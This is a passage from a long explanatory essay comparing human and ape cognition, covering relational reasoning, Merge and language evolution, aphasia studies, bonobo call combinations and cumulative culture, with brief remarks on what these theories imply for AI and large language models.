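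Louise Barrett, who studies primate behaviour, objected that the difference may lie largely outside the head. People can work out a syllogism by imagining overlapping circles, perhaps only because somebody first drew such circles on paper. Gordon Burghardt's objection concerned the meaning of "kind". A gradual drop in temperature turns water into ice, which behaves very differently, and gradual change might transform a mind in the same way once it crosses a threshold. Cantlon and Piantadosi hold a similar view, and the behavioural evidence doesn't rule it out.

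In *Darwin's triumph*, their reply to the commentaries, Penn, Holyoak and Povinelli (2008) concluded that their hypothesis is closer to Darwin's views than to those of many of their own contemporaries. This is fair as to the size of the gap between human and animal minds, which Darwin called immense, but he would probably have been less happy with the idea that humans have a system no other animal has.

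### Mental programs

The neuroscientist Stanislas Dehaene and his colleagues argue that humans differ from other animals in how they combine symbols. In *Symbols and mental programs* (2022), they propose that humans have several internal languages, for domains such as number, music and shape. Each has a small set of symbols and a way to combine them into programs, which can contain other programs. A mental program for a square might be "draw a line, turn through a right angle, and repeat four times". Shapes with short programs should be easier to recognise and remember than irregular ones, whose programs are longer because they have to specify every side and angle.

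This resembles Cantlon and Piantadosi's model, which describes sequences as short programs. They suspect that animals have the basic operations but too little memory to benefit from them, whereas Dehaene and his colleagues think other primates don't compose symbols in this way at all.

Sablé-Meyer, Fagot and colleagues (2021) tested the idea with four-sided figures in *Sensitivity to geometric shape regularity in humans and baboons*. Participants saw six figures at once and had to pick the odd one out. Five had the same shape, in different sizes and orientations, and the experimenters had moved one corner of the sixth. They moved it by the same amount for every shape, so a learner that judged only by distances should have found squares about as hard as irregular figures. But French adults, French kindergarten children and Himba adults in Namibia who had not been to school all made more errors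 as the figures lost right angles, parallel sides and symmetry.

The baboons first learned to pick out the odd picture among images of other things, which showed that they understood the task. But even after extensive training, they did no better with regular four-sided figures than with irregular ones.

The researchers then compared both species with two kinds of model. One was a convolutional neural network trained to recognise photographs, which processes an image by combining local visual features. Its pattern of difficulty resembled the baboons'. The other was a symbolic model that described each shape by exact properties, such as whether two sides were equal or parallel, and only this model accounted for the human results. Because the test needs no words and little memory for sequences, the difference it found is harder to explain away than those in most comparisons between species.

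The inference from these results to symbols in the brain is less certain. Campbell, Kumar and colleagues (2024), in *Human-Like Geometric Abstraction in Large Pre-trained Neural Networks*, gave similar tests to larger vision models trained on far more data. These models were more sensitive to regularity and behaved more like people, although nobody had built geometric symbols into them. They may have developed something equivalent, or they may have learned from many human-made pictures that right angles and parallel lines matter. In either case, a human pattern of errors does not prove that a mind started with symbols. The difference between people and baboons remains, but it could lie in what each species readily learns.

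### A simulation that removes abilities

*From Basic Affordances to Symbolic Thought* (Hummel and Heaton, 2025) investigated what special machinery, if any, role-based reasoning needs by removing parts of a working model of human analogy. The model, LISA, is a network of simulated neurons that Hummel had developed with Holyoak. It links each role to whatever fills it by making their neurons fire at the same time. To represent that a lion is larger than a monkey, the neurons for "larger" fire in step with those for "lion", and the neurons for "smaller" fire in step with those for "monkey" at a different moment. To represent that a monkey is larger than a lion, "larger" fires with "monkey" and "smaller" with "lion". Hummel and Heaton call this dynamic binding and think that even insects can do it, so it can't be what sets humans apart.

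They varied two further abilities. The first is joining several roles into one relation, so that "larger" and "smaller" are parts of a single fact. They removed this ability by replacing each relation with two separate descriptions, such as "the box is large" and "the toy is small". The second is structure mapping, which means working out which element of one situation corresponds to which element of another, and using the matches found so far to guide the next. They removed this by setting the rate at which LISA learns such matches to zero.

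Each of the four resulting versions of the model attempted four tasks. In every task, the model had one example in memory and had to decide whether something true of a remembered object also applied to an object in front of it. The objects' own features never revealed the answer, and in the three harder tasks, superficial similarities suggested the wrong one.

| Task | Binding only | With relations | With mapping | With both |
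|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can I walk on this surface? | solved | solved | solved | solved |
| Can this toy go on top of that box? | failed | solved | failed | solved |
| Can I fish for termites with this stick? | failed | failed | solved | solved |
| Where does the water go in an unfamiliar coffee maker? | failed | failed | failed | solved |

A seventeenth simulation gave the simplest model relations in memory but not in perception, and the model still failed the toy task. Hummel and Heaton compare this to Balint's syndrome, in which brain damage leaves people able to see only one object at a time. They predict that these patients will be unable to judge whether one unfamiliar object can go on top of another, which researchers could test.

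The coffee maker shows why the last task needs both abilities. The water tank sits beside the filter basket in the remembered machine and above it in the new one. The model has to use the connection between tank and basket to identify the new tank, because the individual features favour a wrong match. It then has to retain that match while it determines where to pour the water. A model with only relations finds the right tank but can't use the match afterwards, while a model with only mapping doesn't find the tank at all.

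These results show that neither ability can replace the other within LISA, but not that every possible mind needs both. Hummel and Heaton designed each task to require particular abilities and wrote the features of the objects by hand. They report that the last results were exactly as expected. Nothing evolved in the simulation, although the paper's subtitle calls it a "computational phylogenesis", meaning a reconstruction of evolutionary history. The researchers started with a model of human reasoning and removed abilities from it, which provides little evidence about the order in which animals acquired them.

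Hummel and Heaton suggest that symbolic thought appeared so late because two mutations had to occur in the same organism. One reason to doubt this is that, according to their own table, each ability is useful without the other, so natural selection could have spread one through a population long before the second appeared. They also speculate that rats and bumblebees may represent some relations, and that chimpanzees may use mapping when they choose tools. If they are right, both abilities exist in other animals, and what is new in humans is having the two together. This would be a smaller step than the one Penn and colleagues describe, and easier to reconcile with gradual evolution.

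### What the theory suggests for AI

On this view, enlarging a machine with an ape's abilities would lead to general AI only if the machine also acquired a way to represent roles and compare relations. Penn and colleagues infer from LISA that such a system is hard to build in a neural network, and therefore unlikely to have come from a larger brain alone. But LISA's designers built its mechanism by hand, so their difficulty is evidence about only one method of design. Evolution produced such a system without a designer, and a training process that adjusts billions of connections might also find a solution different from LISA's.

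Hummel and Heaton acknowledge that large language models challenge their theory, because the models solve at least some analogies without any of LISA's special machinery. These models are transformers, networks that adjust how strongly the parts of each input influence one another, and Hummel and Heaton allow that this adjustment may partly replace dynamic binding. But they suspect that the models still tie roles to the fillers that usually appeared with them in training.

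To illustrate this, they asked three AI systems available in 2025 to draw a tent on the wing of a plane, with the plane parked on the wing of a seagull. The systems fused planes with birds or put objects in the wrong places. This is thin evidence because it rests on a single prompt and tests drawing as well as understanding of relations. Newer systems may well draw the scene correctly. Hummel and Heaton expect training to remove particular errors like these but leave the general weakness. To test that, researchers would have to keep inventing combinations that no training data contains and see whether the error rate falls for those too.

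The amount of training is a better argument that language models lack a mechanism humans have. A model learns from more text than a person could read in thousands of years, whereas children learn to converse in about three years. A machine that represents relations poorly could compensate by learning from an enormous number of examples. It would have trouble mainly where examples are scarce, as in new science.

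If engineers did have to find the mechanism, it could arrive abruptly. Hummel and Heaton think a system that can already map one structure onto another needs only a comparatively small addition to carry whole sets of conclusions from a familiar problem to a new one.

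## The view that language made the difference

Penn and his co-authors think people could not have language without first being able to reason about relations. Other researchers start from language itself, the most obvious thing that people have and apes lack, but they disagree about what evolved and why. The linguist Noam Chomsky and his collaborators think a small, recent genetic change gave people a new way of combining ideas, which they used for thinking before anyone used it to communicate. Steven Pinker, Ray Jackendoff and others think language evolved gradually because communication was useful.

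### Building a sentence with Merge

In *The Faculty of Language*, Hauser, Chomsky and Fitch (2002) distinguished two senses of "language faculty". The broad sense includes everything people use for language, such as hearing, control of the tongue, and concepts, while the narrow sense includes only what is unique to humans and to language. Their central hypothesis was that the narrow faculty consists of recursion alone, which lets people produce an unlimited range of sentences from a limited stock of words.

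Chomsky calls the basic operation Merge. It joins two elements into a unit, which can itself be joined to something else. Berwick and Chomsky (2019), in *All or nothing*, define Merge as forming a set with two members. They represent the structure of "Where are you going?" as nested sets, which Merge can build in five steps.

| Step | What Merge joins | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | "going" and "where" | {going, where} |
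| 2 | "are" and the result so far | {are, {going, where}} |
| 3 | "you" and the result so far | {you, {are, {going, where}}} |
| 4 | a copy of "are" and the result so far | {are, {you, {are, {going, where}}}} |
| 5 | a copy of "where" and the result so far | {where, {are, {you, {are, {going, where}}}}} |

Speakers pronounce only the outermost copy of each word, which gives "where are you going". The silent copy explains why listeners hear "where" at the front but understand it as the destination of "going". The first three steps join separate items, which linguists call external Merge. The last two steps take an item from inside the structure and join it to the whole, which linguists call internal Merge.

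A set has no order, so {the, book} is the same set as {book, the}. Berwick and Chomsky think this is right for language, because grammar depends on how words nest and not on how close together they are. In "Instinctively, birds that fly swim", for example, "instinctively" describes the swimming, although "fly" is the nearer verb. They infer that word order is part of speaking or signing, and that these came later. On this view, the first person with Merge could have combined concepts into new thoughts even with no one to talk to.

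### Language as an adaptation for communication

Pinker and Paul Bloom argued in 1990 that language is too complex to be an accident. It has many parts that work together to convey who did what to whom, and natural selection is the only known process that produces such useful complexity. Pinker and Jackendoff (2005) proposed testing this by asking how many features are specific to language. If many are, selection probably acted on language itself, but if language is a minor extension of abilities that other primates have, a chance mutation might explain it.

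They thought the evidence favoured selection, because much of grammar doesn't involve recursion. Languages have sound systems, case endings, agreement between subjects and verbs, and tens of thousands of words that children learn quickly. In a later reply, Jackendoff and Pinker (2005) added that recursion also occurs in vision, so it can't be the only development that gave humans language.

Fitch, Hauser and Chomsky objected that many of these examples were irrelevant to their original argument, and asked for more comparative research and less "adaptive storytelling". Their objection is fair for anything that language shares with other abilities, such as breath control. But if case endings depend on mechanisms that no other animal has and that do nothing outside language, then by their own definition the narrow faculty includes more than recursion.

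Modern languages look like efficient codes. *Language is primarily a tool for communication rather than thought* (Fedorenko, Piantadosi and Gibson, 2024) reviews evidence that frequent words tend to be short and that words that depend on each other tend to be close together, which makes sentences easier to produce and understand. In "Alfred said that Zoe gave pizza to monkeys who wanted bananas", the steps from each word to the word it depends on add up to 13. If "to" came at the end and the other words kept their order, the total would be 20. Few languages combine word-order rules in this way. In all 37 languages that one study examined, related words were closer together in real sentences than in randomly reordered ones.

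Chomsky has long argued that ambiguity makes language badly suited to communication. Fedorenko and colleagues reply that listeners can usually work out the meaning from context, so speakers can save effort by reusing short words. They add that ambiguity is harder to explain if language is for thinking, since people's own thoughts don't seem ambiguous to them.

All this is good evidence of what purpose languages serve today, but weaker evidence of how the ability to learn them began. Speakers gradually drop what is hard to say or learn, so a language could become efficient over the centuries even if the mental abilities behind it evolved for thought. Fedorenko and colleagues accordingly make no strong claim about origins.

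### Could one mutation be enough?

*How Could Language Have Evolved?* (Bolhuis, Tattersall, Chomsky and Berwick, 2014) argues that Merge explains why language is recent and stable. According to *A bounded hierarchy framework for the evolution of syntax*, supporters of Merge usually place its origin between 200,000 and 60,000 years ago. They argue that this left too little time for a long series of changes, and that Merge could not have evolved in stages anyway, because it forms sets and nobody can form half a set.

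Martins and Boeckx (2019), in *Language evolution and complexity considerations*, call this the "no half-Merge" fallacy, because an operation can be simple to define and still have a long evolutionary history. They suggest that external Merge might have evolved before internal Merge. Berwick and Chomsky accept the general point but reject the suggestion. They say that external and internal Merge are each plain Merge with a restriction added, so a history in which the restricted versions came first is more complicated and needs strong evidence.

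That reply compares the length of definitions, which is weak evidence of the number of mutations. A brain has to store the sets it forms and find items inside them, and an ability to join two words without ever reusing the result might be much easier to evolve. *Minimalism in the Light of Biology* makes the related argument that joining things in pairs, doing so repeatedly, and moving items within a structure are separable properties, which look indivisible only because linguists group them under the name "Merge". Berwick and Chomsky also agree that many evolutionary steps came before Merge. Their single step is therefore only the last in a series, which is a much weaker claim than that language appeared all at once.

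The argument about time is easier to check, because population geneticists can calculate how likely a mutation is to spread. De Boer, Thompson and colleagues (2020), in *Evolutionary Dynamics Do Not Motivate a Single-Mutant Theory of Human Language*, did this while granting Berwick and Chomsky's assumptions. They took a window of about 100,000 years and a breeding population of at most 15,000 or so. Suppose people with the mutation leave 1 + s times as many children as others. In a population of this size, the formula that de Boer and colleagues use for the chance that a single new mutation eventually spreads to everyone is very nearly

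p = 1 − e^(−2s/(2 + s)).

A mutation that doubles the number of children its carriers have (s = 1) has a 49 per cent chance of spreading. One that adds 1 per cent (s = 0.01) has a chance of about 1 per cent, because random events will usually eliminate it while it is still rare. A mutation with a large benefit is therefore much more likely to spread if it occurs.

But large beneficial mutations are very rare. Suppose, for illustration, that the advantages of beneficial mutations follow an exponential distribution with an average of 5 per cent. Over a third then have an advantage of at least 5 per cent, but only about two in a billion have an advantage of 100 per cent or more. A mutation with a 100 per cent advantage is about ten times as likely to spread as one with a 5 per cent advantage, which is far too little to make up for its rarity. Several smaller mutations can also spread through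 a population at the same time. De Boer and colleagues conclude that the most likely history is a medium number of mutations with medium effects.

The calculation doesn't rule out a single mutation, since nobody has measured how the effects of mutations on the human mind are distributed, and an unlikely event may still have happened. But it does show that we don't have to assume a single mutation just because time was short.

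One result in the same analysis supports Chomsky's view. De Boer and colleagues find that a mutation is far less likely to spread if its benefit depends on how many others share it. This would hold back a mutation useful only for conversation, because the first person to have it would have nobody to talk to, but not one that improves private thought. Defenders of gradual evolution can answer that a child slightly better at working out what others meant would have benefited immediately, provided the others were already communicating somehow.

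### Does thought run on language?

If people think in language, those who lose language should lose the ability to think. Chomsky wrote that a severe deficit of language would bring a severe deficit of thought, as Zimmer (2024) recounts in the New York Times. Evelina Fedorenko, who leads much of the research against this view, heard about it as a student in Chomsky's class and was puzzled by the lack of evidence for it.

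Aphasia is the loss of language through brain damage, usually from a stroke. People with severe aphasia may be unable to follow or produce sentences. Fedorenko and colleagues report that some of them can still do arithmetic and algebra, plan, find their way around, work out causes, and understand what another person falsely believes. Conversely, some people with brain damage reason poorly but speak normally, and certain genetic disorders impair intelligence much more than grammar.

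Formal logic is a more demanding test, because a logical argument looks much like a series of sentences. In *Evidence from formal logical reasoning reveals that the language of thought is not natural language*, Kean, Fung and colleagues (2026) tested two men, S.A. and G.S., who had lost most of their grammar as adults. Neither could reliably tell who splashed whom in "The diver splashed the dolphin". In one task, the men saw one list of numbers turn into another, for instance 5, 7 into 7, 5, 7, and had to discover the rule and apply it to new lists. S.A. found 19 of 25 rules and G.S. 39 of 40, and neither differed reliably from people of his age without brain damage. When asked to complete patterns of shapes, they solved 25 and 26 of 30 problems, about two standard deviations above the average for their ages.

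Two people is a very small sample, but severe aphasia that leaves enough of the rest of the brain intact is rare. Two may be enough here, because if grammar were necessary for this kind of reasoning, nobody who had lost it would be expected to do well.

Brain imaging can test whether healthy people use language to reason, even if patients manage some other way. Early studies seemed to show that language and reasoning used the same brain regions. According to Zimmer, this was partly because researchers averaged the scans of many volunteers, whose language regions are in slightly different places. Fedorenko's group instead finds each person's language network by comparing their brain activity when they read sentences and when they read strings of made-up words, then scans the same person doing other tasks. They find that the network responds to speech, writing and signing but hardly at all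 to arithmetic, computer code or puzzles.

Kean and colleagues scanned 29 adults, at least 17 of them on each logic task. Discovering a rule activated the language network slightly more than applying one, but reading sentences had an effect more than four times as large. Making shape patterns harder did not reliably change the network's activity. Verbal arguments activated it because people had to read them, but harder arguments activated it no more than easy ones. Finding rules and completing harder patterns relied more on a network that supports many demanding tasks, while harder verbal deduction relied more on regions outside both networks.

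Drijvers, Small and Skipper reply that researchers hide much of the brain activity involved in language, which the three think is spread widely across the brain, when they subtract one condition from another and average the results. If so, low activity in the "language network" wouldn't mean that language is absent. This is a reasonable criticism of the scans, but it doesn't explain how S.A. and G.S. could reason. The philosopher Guy Dove told Zimmer that people can think without language but that it may improve their thinking, for example when someone thinking about democracy rehearses a conversation about it. Kean and colleagues agree that words can help, much as digits and diagrams do, by letting people set down part of a problem while they work on the rest.

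Watumull (2024) offers the most Chomskyan defence in *Language Is a “Quite Useless” Tool*. He complains that Fedorenko and colleagues never define "language" or "thought", and doubts that anyone can infer what language does from where the brain is active. He takes language to be Merge, an internal operation that creates thoughts, only a few of which people speak aloud. On this definition, a stroke might destroy a man's ability to turn thoughts into sentences and to understand other people's sentences, but leave Merge intact.

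No experiment with aphasic patients can refute this, but it makes the theory less distinctive. S.A. and G.S. had severe problems understanding and producing grammar in both speech and writing. If Merge survived in them, it is a general ability to combine ideas, and language in the ordinary sense is not what made humans unusual. Merge would then be close to the system for representing relations that Penn and his colleagues propose, or to the mental programs that Dehaene and his colleagues propose.

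### Learning concepts through language

Adults who have lost language had already used it for decades, so these patients show that people can use concepts without words, but not that they could have acquired those concepts without words. Kean and colleagues say that their study doesn't address this.

Some evidence suggests that words help children reason about relations. Naming the relation helped three-year-olds on the matching task, and children also do better on some other relational tests when an adult calls the bigger object "daddy" and the smaller one "baby". Carey (2023), in *Do nonlinguistic creatures deploy mental symbols for logical connectives in reasoning?*, sees no good evidence that creatures without language have mental symbols for words like "or" and "not". One study that Kean and colleagues cite suggests that infants can reason by elimination before they can talk, while others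 find that children as old as two and a half fail simple tests of this. Those failures may result from undeveloped attention and memory rather than a lack of words.

Deaf children born to hearing parents who don't know a sign language may go for years with little or no access to language. Fedorenko and colleagues report that this harms their development in many ways and delays some kinds of reasoning. Even so, these people can learn mathematics, reason about relations and build up rich knowledge of the world. This counts strongly against the idea that a child needs a full language to form any abstract concept. It is weaker evidence against the idea that a child needs some form of communication, because these children often invent gestures to use with their families and live among people who show them things.

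The most plausible view is therefore that language speeds up the learning of concepts and makes many more available. Few people would work out the concept of a prime number or a virus by themselves, but once they have it, they can use it without words. On this view, language could account for much of the difference between human and ape achievements even if no thought takes place in English.

### How far other apes get

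Kanzi, a bonobo born in 1980, came closer to understanding human sentences than almost any other animal. As an infant, he was present while researchers tried to teach his adoptive mother to communicate by pressing symbols on a keyboard. She learned little, but Kanzi began to use the symbols without any training and came to understand a good deal of spoken English.

Sue Savage-Rumbaugh and her colleagues compared Kanzi, an eight-year-old bonobo, with Alia, a two-year-old girl. Each heard 660 spoken requests. Most were new, and some, such as to make a toy dog bite a toy snake, were odd enough that guessing would rarely work. In the main part of the test, the speaker was out of sight so that neither could pick up clues from her face or hands. Kanzi carried out about 72 per cent of the requests correctly and Alia about 66 per cent.

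The linguist Robert Truswell went back to the records and found a difference that the overall scores don't show. He looked at requests with two objects joined by "and", such as to bring someone the milk and the lighter. Alia got about two thirds of these right but Kanzi only about a fifth, often because he dealt with one object and ignored the other. To understand such a request, a listener has to treat "the milk and the lighter" as a unit and apply the verb to all of it, which is what Merge makes possible. Kanzi did well on many other requests that mentioned two objects, so a poor memory doesn't easily explain the failures. Perhaps he relied on word meanings and word order. However, this evidence comes from a small number of requests and only one bonobo. Alia soon overtook Kanzi, and his own messages on the keyboard rarely went beyond two or three symbols.

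Wild apes also combine calls, and researchers want to know whether these combinations are compositional, meaning that the meaning of the whole depends on the meanings of the parts and how they are put together. *Bonobo vocal communication and the evolution of compositionality* (Berthet, 2025) distinguishes a trivial form of compositionality from a non-trivial one. In the trivial form, the meanings add up, so a "blond dancer" is someone who is blond and who dances. "Bad dancer" is non-trivial because "bad" modifies "dancer", and the person described needn't be a bad person.

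Berthet, Surbeck and Townsend (2025), in *Extensive compositionality in the vocal system of bonobos*, looked for both forms of compositionality in wild bonobos. In about 700 recordings, they noted some 300 features of what was happening around each call, such as whether the group was feeding or travelling. They borrowed a technique from computational linguistics that estimates a word's meaning from the contexts in which it appears. This gave each call a position in a space of meanings, with calls made in similar situations close together. The researchers compared each combination's position with those of its parts to judge whether its meaning derived from theirs, and whether it was more than their sum. Every type of call appeared in at least one compositional combination, and three combinations were non-trivial.

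A team led by Cédric Girard-Buttoz published a similar study of chimpanzees in the Taï Forest of Ivory Coast in the same year. The team used 4,323 recordings of 53 animals to compare 16 two-call combinations with their individual calls. Some combinations seemed to add the meanings of the two calls or make one of them more specific. Others had a meaning that neither call suggested, as an idiom does.

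The main weakness of this evidence is that both studies infer meaning from when animals call. A bonobo that is both nervous and eager for company might make a call for each state, one after the other. The pair would then occur in unusual situations even if no listener combined their meanings. Playback experiments, in which researchers play a recording and watch how animals react, test what listeners understand, but they are slow. One sceptic said in Scientific American's *Bonobos’ Complex Calls Share an Extraordinary Trait with Human Language* that he would find the method more challenging if researchers applied it to bacteria and found nothing. Simon Townsend, one of the bonobo researchers, replied that non-trivial combinations may be more common in animals than people assume, but he doubted they would be extensive outside primates.

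In University of Zurich's *Bonobos combine calls*, Townsend also infers from the team's results that human ancestors used compositional calls extensively at least 7 million years ago, because closely related species usually inherit shared traits from a common ancestor. But in Harvard Gazette's *Turns out bonobos talk a lot like humans* (2025), he says such calls may help species with complex social lives keep up their relationships at a distance. If complex social life strongly favours such calls, the human line could have developed them independently.

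Townsend told NBC News that his team would never say bonobos have language, as quoted in Smithsonian Magazine's *There Might Be Something Human in the Way Bonobos Communicate*. Even if both studies are right about meaning, they cover only pairs of calls, and don't show an ape using a pair as one element of something larger, as Merge does from the second step onwards. They make it doubtful that only humans combine meanings, but leave open whether only humans can do so without limit. They also make it easier to imagine language evolving gradually, since a species that joins calls in pairs already has something like the half-Merge that Berwick and Chomsky consider unnecessary.

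### What a machine could learn from text

Merge is trivial to program. Programmers have used recursion since around 1960, and any laptop can nest sets far more deeply than a person can nest clauses. Early recursive programs were nowhere near general AI, so Merge can't be all that separates a simple machine from a human mind. Chomsky's supporters can answer that Merge also needs human concepts to combine. That is plausible, but then much of the difficulty of building general AI is in producing those concepts, which the theory of Merge does little to explain.

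Large language models learn mainly by predicting text, so what they can learn depends largely on what text contains. If learning a language gives children many of their concepts, text may carry much of what makes human thought powerful, and a machine could acquire it by reading. Alternatively, text may be a record of thinking done outside the brain's language areas. A machine might then learn how people express their conclusions without learning how to reach them. The linguist Kyle Mahowald drew on this second possibility when he told Zimmer in 2024 that fluent text may or may not have coherent thought behind it.

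The evidence from aphasia and brain scans can't decide between them. It shows that adult brains use different tissue for grammar and for reasoning, but a network trained to predict text doesn't have to copy this division or learn only grammar. Being able to work out a proof, for example, helps in predicting its last line. *The Larger Language Mistake*, by the blogger rollofthedice2, makes a similar point in reply to a writer who had used Fedorenko's work to dismiss language models. It argues that even if language only reflects thought, it has to preserve some of thought's structure. *What Does It Mean to Understand Language?* (Casto, Ivanova and colleagues, 2025) holds that people understand a text by building a mental model of the situation it describes. A machine that predicted text well enough might have to do something equivalent.

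People leave some of their thinking out of the written record, which limits how much of it a learner can recover. A published proof rarely includes the failed attempts, and hardly anyone writes down how to keep their balance. Developers can supply some of what is missing by training a model further on problems whose answers they can check. Fedorenko and colleagues think language changed the human species mainly by letting each generation pass on what it had learned. If they are right, the most valuable thing in text is the knowledge people have added over thousands of years, rather than its grammar.

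## The view that culture made the difference

A person who grew up alone would invent very little of what people know, however good their brain. Researchers who think culture made the difference argue that people learn from one another so well that knowledge and skills build up over generations beyond what one individual could invent. They call this cumulative culture. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science traces the idea to Bernard Mandeville, who stressed in 1714 that innovation often takes time and joint effort rather than individual genius.

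Culture can't be the whole explanation, because apes that grow up among people still don't learn to hold a conversation or do algebra. Human infants must have something that lets them absorb what the people around them know. The psychologist Michael Tomasello thinks it is a new set of social skills and motives. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich puts more weight on how members of a group copy and improve each other's techniques.

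### Shared goals and faithful copying

Tomasello calls his proposed adaptation shared intentionality, the ability and desire to form joint goals with others, attend to things together, and teach. Two people carrying a table through a doorway can adjust to each other because each knows what both are trying to do. Great apes understand something of what others see and want, but in Tomasello's view they use this understanding mostly to compete.

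Laland and Seed review some of the evidence. Human infants point to inform others from twelve months, sometimes about objects useful only to the other person. Other apes don't point to help. When a task needs two partners, five-year-olds keep working until both have a reward, whereas other apes leave as soon as they have their own.

People also copy more faithfully than chimpanzees do. Tomasello's early experiments suggested that chimpanzees emulate, aiming for the same result in their own way, while children imitate the actions themselves. Tomasello (2018) acknowledges that later research has softened this contrast. But children will copy even a useless step, such as tapping a box before raking out the reward, and chimpanzees generally won't.

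Copying steps that seem useless helps when the learner can't tell which steps matter. Henrich's example is bitter cassava, a root that contains cyanide. Tukanoan people in the Amazon scrape, grate, wash and boil it, and leave part of it to stand for two days. Someone who skipped a step might notice nothing wrong for years while the cyanide slowly harmed them. No one needs to understand the chemistry as long as each generation follows the recipe. The same habit also has a drawback. Laland and Seed mention that children are less likely to discover what else a new object can do if a knowledgeable adult has shown them one use for it.

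Henrich calls a society's network of minds its collective brain. He argues that most inventions are lucky accidents, small improvements or new combinations of existing ideas, so the number of inventions depends on how many people there are, how well they are connected and how accurately they copy one another. Żuromski and Pacholik-Żuromska (2024), in *Socio-cultural brain reprogramming*, quote his summary that we stand on "the shoulders of a very large pyramid of hobbits".

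### How copying feeds on itself

Accurate copying matters because it strongly affects how many techniques a group can keep. Suppose each technique a group knows has a probability f of reaching the next generation, and each generation invents one new technique. The number of techniques then levels off at 1/(1 − f), which is 10 if f is 0.9 and 100 if f is 0.99. Halving the rate of copying failures doubles this number, even though the group is no more inventive.

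A growing stock of useful techniques starts a feedback loop. When a group knows only a few, a child with a slightly better brain for copying gains little, and the gain may not make up for the extra food the brain needs. When there are a hundred techniques to learn, the same brain helps the child much more. Natural selection then favours larger brains and longer childhoods, the next generations copy better, and the stock grows again. Culture also changes the rest of the body. People who cook, for example, can survive with smaller teeth and a shorter gut, and once they have evolved these, they can't easily do without cooking.

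The loop is hard to start, which may be why it is rare. Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson pointed out in the 1990s that the first good imitator in a group has almost nothing worth imitating. So copying probably improved for some other reason at first, perhaps because individuals could already understand what others were trying to do.

*Limits to Learning*, an online essay that applies Henrich's ideas to AI, concludes from the loop that the difference in individual intelligence between chimpanzees and humans is "small to none". This doesn't follow, because if a million years of selection favoured brains that absorb culture, people should now be born with brains that are much better at absorbing it. The psychologist Cecilia Heyes argues more carefully for a smaller role for genes. In her view, cultural evolution produced some of our mental abilities themselves, including the understanding of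 other minds, and children learn these abilities from adults much as they learn to read.

If apes lack shared intentionality altogether, Tomasello's theory implies that humans differ from them in kind, at least in social life. A modest improvement in copying could start the feedback loop, so that explanation doesn't require a difference in kind.

### The same tests for apes and toddlers

If human infants start with special social skills, they should outperform apes at social tasks before they do so at anything else. Herrmann, Call, Tomasello and colleagues tested this in *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition* (2007). They studied 106 chimpanzees and 32 orangutans from African and Indonesian sanctuaries and 105 German children aged two and a half, who had been talking for about a year but were years away from school. Every participant took the same sixteen tasks, which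 took three to five hours in total and covered two domains, physical and social, with three scales in each. The table gives the percentage of correct responses.

| Scale | Typical task | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Space | follow hidden food as its container moves | 71 | 71 | 60 |
| Quantities | choose the larger amount | 67 | 68 | 63 |
| Causality | find food from the noise it makes; use a tool | 65 | 66 | 55 |
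| **Physical average** | | **68** | **68** | **59** |
| Social learning | solve a problem after seeing the solution | 86 | 10 | 7 |
| Communication | use a person's cue to find food | 72 | 57 | 55 |
| Theory of mind | work out what someone was trying to do | 65 | 40 | 36 |
| **Social average** | | **74** | **36** | **33** |

Herrmann and colleagues concluded that the children were no better than chimpanzees at dealing with the physical world but far better at dealing with other minds. They took this as evidence against the idea that people simply have more general intelligence, which should have raised the children's scores in both domains equally.

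The pattern is less clear in the scores for individual tasks. Social learning was one task with three trials, but it makes up a third of the social average. Without it, the children's lead over the chimpanzees falls from 38 points to 20. The tie on causality depends even more on one task, a single trial in which participants had to use a stick to reach a reward. It was completed by 74 per cent of the chimpanzees and 23 per cent of the children. On the other three causality tasks, the children averaged about 80 per cent and the chimpanzees 63. Herrmann and colleagues acknowledge that people may therefore be special in having a general understanding of hidden causes, including other people's thoughts. That would bring their result close to the theory of Penn and his co-authors.

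### Did the tests favour the children?

People designed and ran all the tests, so only the apes had to learn from another species. The primatologist Frans de Waal raised this problem in the Los Angeles Times' *‘Cultural intelligence’ gives toddlers advantage over chimps*. De Waal, Boesch and colleagues (2008) continued the dispute in a letter in the journal *Science*, *Comparing social skills of children and apes*. Herrmann and colleagues answer that in earlier studies with the same social tasks, whether an ape dealt with a human or another ape made no significant difference. They add that the apes were bolder than the children around new people and objects, so fear is unlikely to explain the apes' low scores.

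Leavens, Bard and Hopkins (2017), in *The mismeasure of ape social cognition*, argue that nearly all such comparisons of apes with children have the same faults. The apes sit behind mesh and the children don't. The apes are usually years older, and few have had a child's daily practice with pointing and other human gestures. In an earlier study of pointing, the two apes that had grown up in human surroundings did about as well as the children. Small details of procedure can matter too. In one study, children pointed at a distant toy from where they stood, whereas apes walked up to distant food before gesturing. But the toy was less than two metres away and the food was six. When Leavens and colleagues offered 166 chimpanzees food at distances like those in the children's test, about half signalled from where they were, as about half of the children had.

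Tomasello and Call (2008), in *Assessing the validity of ape-human comparisons*, had already replied to similar criticism from Christophe Boesch, who studies wild chimpanzees. They argue that experimenters control for most of these problems, and that captive apes, especially those raised by people, seem if anything more skilled than wild ones. The last point also supports their critics, because it means that upbringing matters.

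Being tested through mesh by another species should have lowered the chimpanzees' scores on the physical tests too, but they tied with the children on those. A general disadvantage is therefore a poor explanation for the gap on the social tests. Practice with human gestures is a better one, because it would help mainly on the social tests. It could account for much of the gap in communication, but it much less easily explains the gap in social learning, where the scores were 86 and 10 per cent. The apes' habits may also have contributed to that gap. When the problem was to get food out of a plastic tube, many apes tried to bite or break it open.

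Cantlon and Piantadosi argue instead that social learning is simply harder than other kinds of learning. Someone watching a demonstration has to take it in passively and at another individual's pace, while someone experimenting alone can repeat a step whenever they like. A species with less information capacity would fall furthest behind on social learning tasks, even if it had no special social deficit. They also argue that an innate interest in other people mostly affects how often a child encounters something worth learning. Apes in human homes encounter such things constantly and still don't learn what children learn.

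Against this, Tomasello and Moll (2010) report that the battery showed no general factor, meaning that individuals who did well on some tasks didn't tend to do well on all of them. But this doesn't prove that species differ only in specialised skills, because differences among individuals and differences between species may have different causes. The participants' ages matter more, since the chimpanzees were ten years old on average and the children were two and a half. A toddler's memory and attention will keep developing for years, so a tie on the physical tests at that age is compatible with a large general advantage later. To distinguish between the theories, experimenters would have to teach each species the same skill both by demonstration and by solitary practice, and compare the learning rates. Cantlon and Piantadosi admit that researchers have rarely done this.

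### Animals that learn what they can't invent

For a long time, researchers thought that other animals had traditions but no cumulative culture. They argued that each chimpanzee could in principle have invented any behaviour it picked up from others. Two experiments published in 2024 tested this claim.

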